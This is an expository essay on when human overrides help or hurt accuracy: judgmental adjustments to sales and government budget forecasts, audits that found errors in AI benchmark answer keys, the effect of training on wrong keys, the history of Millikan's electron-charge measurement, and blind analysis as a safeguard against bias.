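*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Three were manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products) that forecast monthly, and one was a retailer that forecast weekly. In each company, software projected a product's sales from its past sales. Staff from marketing, sales and production then met and changed the forecasts they thought were wrong, for example because they were planning a promotion. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer changed 14% in one group of products and 8% in another. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes the data in more detail.

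In three of the four companies, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. One likely reason is that people make large changes when they have information that the software lacks, and small ones when they only have a hunch.

The results also differed by direction. The table uses the 2006 figures and gives errors as a percentage of actual sales.

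| | Manufacturers, upward | Manufacturers, downward | Retailer, upward | Retailer, downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the wrong direction | 34% | 28% | 51% | 21% |
| Average error, before and after | 29%, 40% | 47%, 27% | 32%, 65% | 41%, 29% |
| Median error, before and after | 20%, 18% | 21%, 16% | 21%, 43% | 25%, 21% |

A change goes in the wrong direction if, for example, staff raise a forecast and sales then fall short of the software's original figure. About half the increases the retailer's staff made went in the wrong direction. The software's original forecasts for those products had been too low about as often as too high, so they had no overall bias to correct. After the changes, the median forecast was 39% too high.

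The staff seem to have accepted good news about sales on weaker evidence than bad news, which is a form of one-sided checking. If they were just poor forecasters, we would expect their upward and downward changes to fail about equally often. The manufacturers' next forecasts don't support another explanation Fildes and colleagues considered, that staff were right to expect a rise but expected it too early. When staff followed a change in the wrong direction with an upward one, the new change was also wrong 43% of the time.

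Wishful thinking is only one possible explanation. A planner who will be blamed for empty shelves, but not for a full warehouse, has a reason to deliberately overestimate demand. The forecasters told the researchers they aimed for accuracy, but in an older study of a multinational company, 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts. Upward changes may also involve harder questions, such as how many people will respond to a discount.

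The way the researchers measured errors also exaggerates the gap. A forecast can be 300% too high, but it can't be more than 100% too low, so a few bad upward changes can dominate the average error. This helps explain why the manufacturers' upward changes worsened the average error but slightly improved the median. But it doesn't explain why the retailer's upward changes went in the wrong direction more than twice as often as its downward ones.

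The software was not very good either. For the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal the latest week's gave smaller errors than the software did. Staff therefore had good reason to intervene, but they needed to know whether the software's forecast was too high or too low, and when they raised forecasts they mostly did not know.

Showing people their record may not stop them from overruling a model. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which participants kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that the adjustments made them less accurate and cost them money.

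### Government budgets

Governments have a stronger motive for optimism than a sales team, because a good forecast lets them spend more or tax less. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts in 33 countries with what happened. Forecasts of growth and of the budget balance were too favourable on average, and more so during booms. The error was also larger in longer-range forecasts. A chart in de Rugy's *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts* gives Frankel's average error for the budget balance as 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In an economy of $1 trillion, an error of 1.5% would make the budget balance $15 billion worse than forecast.

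Frankel's data contain only the final forecasts, so they can't show whether officials overruled a sound model or used an optimistic one. Most of the data come from 1999 to 2011, which includes a financial crisis that few forecasters expected, so some of the error may be due to bad luck.

Euro countries provide better evidence of a motive, because their rules limit budget deficits to 3% of GDP. A follow-up study, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, found that every year until the crisis of 2010, most of them forecast deficits below the limit even when their actual deficits were above it. Bad luck could make forecasts too optimistic, but it would not put them so regularly within a legal limit. The rule, which was meant to discipline governments, seems to have made their forecasts worse.

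Since 2000, Chile has had independent panels of experts estimate the long-run trends behind its budget, instead of leaving that judgement to people who want a particular answer. Frankel reports that the country's official forecasts have not been too optimistic, even in booms. Chile is only one country, though, and a government that accepts such panels may already be unusually careful.

### Right answers that graders rejected

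Results eventually show who was right about a sales or budget forecast, but people usually test an AI model by comparing its answers with a key that other people wrote. A grader who marks the model wrong for departing from the key in effect overrules it. How often the grader is right depends on the quality of both the key and the model.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. The table compares a weak model with a strong one and omits questions where both the model and the key are wrong.

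| | Model wrong on 40% of questions | Model wrong on 2% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, key right | 380 | 19 |
| Model right, key wrong | 30 | 49 |
| Share of these disagreements that are the key's fault | 7% | 72% |

The answer key is the same in both columns. An examiner who trusts the key when it disagrees with the weak model is right 93% of the time, but an examiner who does the same with the strong model is usually wrong. Examiners who formed their habits on older models can therefore be as careful as before and still reject answers that are mostly correct ones.

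*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right in the final count. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. These verdicts are fairly credible because the experts had to admit their own mistakes.

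Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking the answers that disagreed with the key, but not those that matched it. This is less of a problem here than it would be on a multiple-choice test, where a model can match a wrong key by chance. Most of the answers were numbers that are very hard to guess, so a model could match a wrong key only by making the same mistake as the expert.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 difficult questions on many subjects. Its makers kept questions that leading models had failed. This makes a test hard, but it also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists. Human reviewers and an AI system compared the keys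 with published research and found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI, which helped to make the exam, later ran its own check and found a lower rate of 18%.

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues audited the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models tried each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the decision. When a question was faulty but fixable, two teams independently proposed repairs, and the second group of experts chose one or combined them.

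| Verdict | Questions |
|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 |
| Revised | 1,143 |
| Still uncertain | 689 |

Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but fewer than 73% had wrong answers, because some were revised only to fix the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. When the auditors changed the question or the answer, models did far better than before. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. The auditors work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen's overall score rose by 8 percentage points, about the same as its rivals'. A more serious concern is that AI models helped with the checking, so the new answer key could contain mistakes that the models share.

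A physics audit led by Yale University shows how the choice of what to check can affect the result. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), specialists re-examined six physics tests. In three sets of problems from public sources, they looked at 152 cases in which graders had marked GPT-5.6 Sol wrong, and found the model's answer at fault in only four. Some of the grading faults were trivial. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Not all of the other 148 answers were right, because some of the questions were too vague to have a right answer.

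For these three sets and the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the specialists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and removed the faulty ones. This raises a score even when faulty questions are equally common among those the model passed and those it failed. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 questions, and ten of the passed questions and ten of the failed ones are faulty. Removing all 20 leaves the score at 50% (40 out of 80), but removing only the ten failed ones raises it to 56% (50 out of 90).

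On the physics part of the exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model got about 95 right before the audit and about 91 after it, so the rise came from removing questions rather than from accepting more answers. The result for another of the six tests, on condensed matter, is more convincing because the specialists removed only one of its 50 questions. They repaired 29, and the score rose from 61% to 87%.

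Tests serve as the answer key in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model repairs real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to have serious faults. The most common fault was that the tests demanded details a correct repair did not need. In one task, the tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned.

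OpenAI counted faulty tasks, not wrongly rejected answers, so the audit doesn't show how many of o3's repairs were right. It does show that expert reviewers can miss many faults. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having three engineers check every task, and at least 16% of the tasks that passed were still faulty. In February 2026 the company recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after finding faults in roughly 30% of the new tasks, as The Decoder reports.

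Such audits take a lot of work, but a first check doesn't have to. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the answer key. The key was wrong for two of the 73 questions. This method can't find errors in the key that most of the models agree with.

All these audits concern questions that specialists can settle by calculation, published research or running code, so they are not evidence that a model is usually right when people reject its answer to a disputed political question.

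### Training a model on a wrong key

An error in an answer key does more damage when a developer uses the key for training. In one common method, a model answers the same question many times, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 70% of its attempts and a particular wrong answer in 10%, and the key lists that wrong answer as correct. Only the wrong answer in the key earns a reward, so the model learns to give it more often. If the model never gives the answer in the key, every attempt scores zero and it learns nothing from the question. The most harmful errors in a key are therefore plausible ones that the model sometimes makes itself.

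The effect can also spread to other questions. If many answer keys contain the same sign error, a model may learn the faulty method behind it. If code tests require a function name that nobody mentioned, training rewards a model for remembering the original programmer's fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, so it had probably seen relevant material during training. A high score on such tasks may therefore reflect memory rather than skill.

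A developer who trains a model on an answer key with a mistake in it isn't suppressing anything, because nobody dislikes the right answer. The developer even has evidence for the change, since an expert wrote the key. But the model still learns to give a wrong answer where it used to give the right one, and its score will go up on a test that uses the same key.

### The story of the electron's charge

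In 1913 Robert Millikan published a measurement of the electron's charge that was about 0.6% too low because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Richard Feynman later said that each new measurement came out slightly higher than the last, until the values settled at the right one. In his account, physicists looked for a mistake when their number was well above Millikan's but "didn't look so hard" when it was close.

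The published values only partly fit this story. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the values its author could find, including these (in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs).

| Year | Physicist | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.592 |
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.592 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.592 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.599 |
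| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.603 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.602 |
| Today | – | Fixed by definition | 1.602 |

Measured values of the electron's charge jumped within about three years, rather than creeping upwards over decades, when physicists began to use X-rays, a method that doesn't depend on the viscosity of air. Only Wadlund's result looks suspiciously close to Millikan's, since Bäcklin's margin of error included the modern value. Two results from 1936 that SciPython lists, 1.585 and 1.607, lie on either side of the right value, which one would not expect if everyone was still following Millikan.

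Feynman gave no source for his account of what the physicists were thinking, and published values can't confirm or refute it. If someone measured 1.602 in 1920, decided the apparatus was faulty and never published, no table would include the result. The story describes a real danger but is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

Historians also argue about whether Millikan discarded inconvenient oil drops. According to the American Physical Society, David Goodstein, a physicist who studied Millikan's notebooks, concluded that Millikan left out drops because the observations were incomplete, not because of the charge they implied.

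### Hiding the result from the person who checks it

Blind analysis is meant to guarantee that kind of independence. A computer alters the data so that researchers don't know their real result until they have nearly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). The psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel-winning physicist Perlmutter (2015) want more scientists to use this method.

When physicists measure the electron's charge, a program could add a secret number, such as 0.013, to every result. A physicist who measured 1.602 would see 1.615. Another who measured 1.592, with a secret number of 0.023, would also see 1.615. Neither would know whether they agreed with Millikan, so neither could use that to decide how hard to look for faults. They would subtract the secret number only after testing the apparatus, settling on a method and writing down their decisions.

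According to Inside Higher Ed, blind analysis is already common in several areas of physics. This shows that the method is practical, but not how much bias it removes. One drawback is that researchers working blind don't see a strange result until the end, and such a result can be a useful clue. Surprisingly large results led the Hamburg scientists to examine their climate model and economists to find the error in the Uzbek data. Researchers who found a mistake after a blind analysis could still fix it, but they should publish the results from both before and after the fix.

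A developer can hide whether an answer came from a chatbot from the person judging it. The specialists who audited the physics tests had both the key and the model's answer. Someone who respects the key's author, or who expects the latest model to be right, might favour that answer. A fairer procedure would give the judge two unlabelled solutions in random order and ask which is correct, if either. An editor would first have to put them into the same format, since a model's style can reveal which solution it wrote. None of the audits described here tested whether hiding the source changes the verdicts. On one test, Ansari and colleagues could not get the official answers, and the specialists worked out the answers themselves, which came close to an independent judgement.

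Researchers can also preregister their analysis, which means writing down how they will analyse the data before they see it, so that they can't choose a method for the result it gives. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* presents blinding as a useful addition, because analysts can still adapt their method to unexpected features of the data without knowing what result the method will give. But blinding takes at least two people, one to disguise the data and one to analyse it, whereas a researcher can preregister alone.

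For sales forecasts, the evidence suggests a rule against small changes, and perhaps one requiring stronger reasons to raise a forecast. Someone auditing an answer key could commit to rechecking a random sample of accepted answers along with the rejected ones. They should also specify beforehand which forms of an answer count as correct. Chandra and colleagues discovered after their final runs that two of their questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted the ones the models had chosen. That was reasonable, but it would have been easier to trust if they had made the rule before seeing which models it would help.
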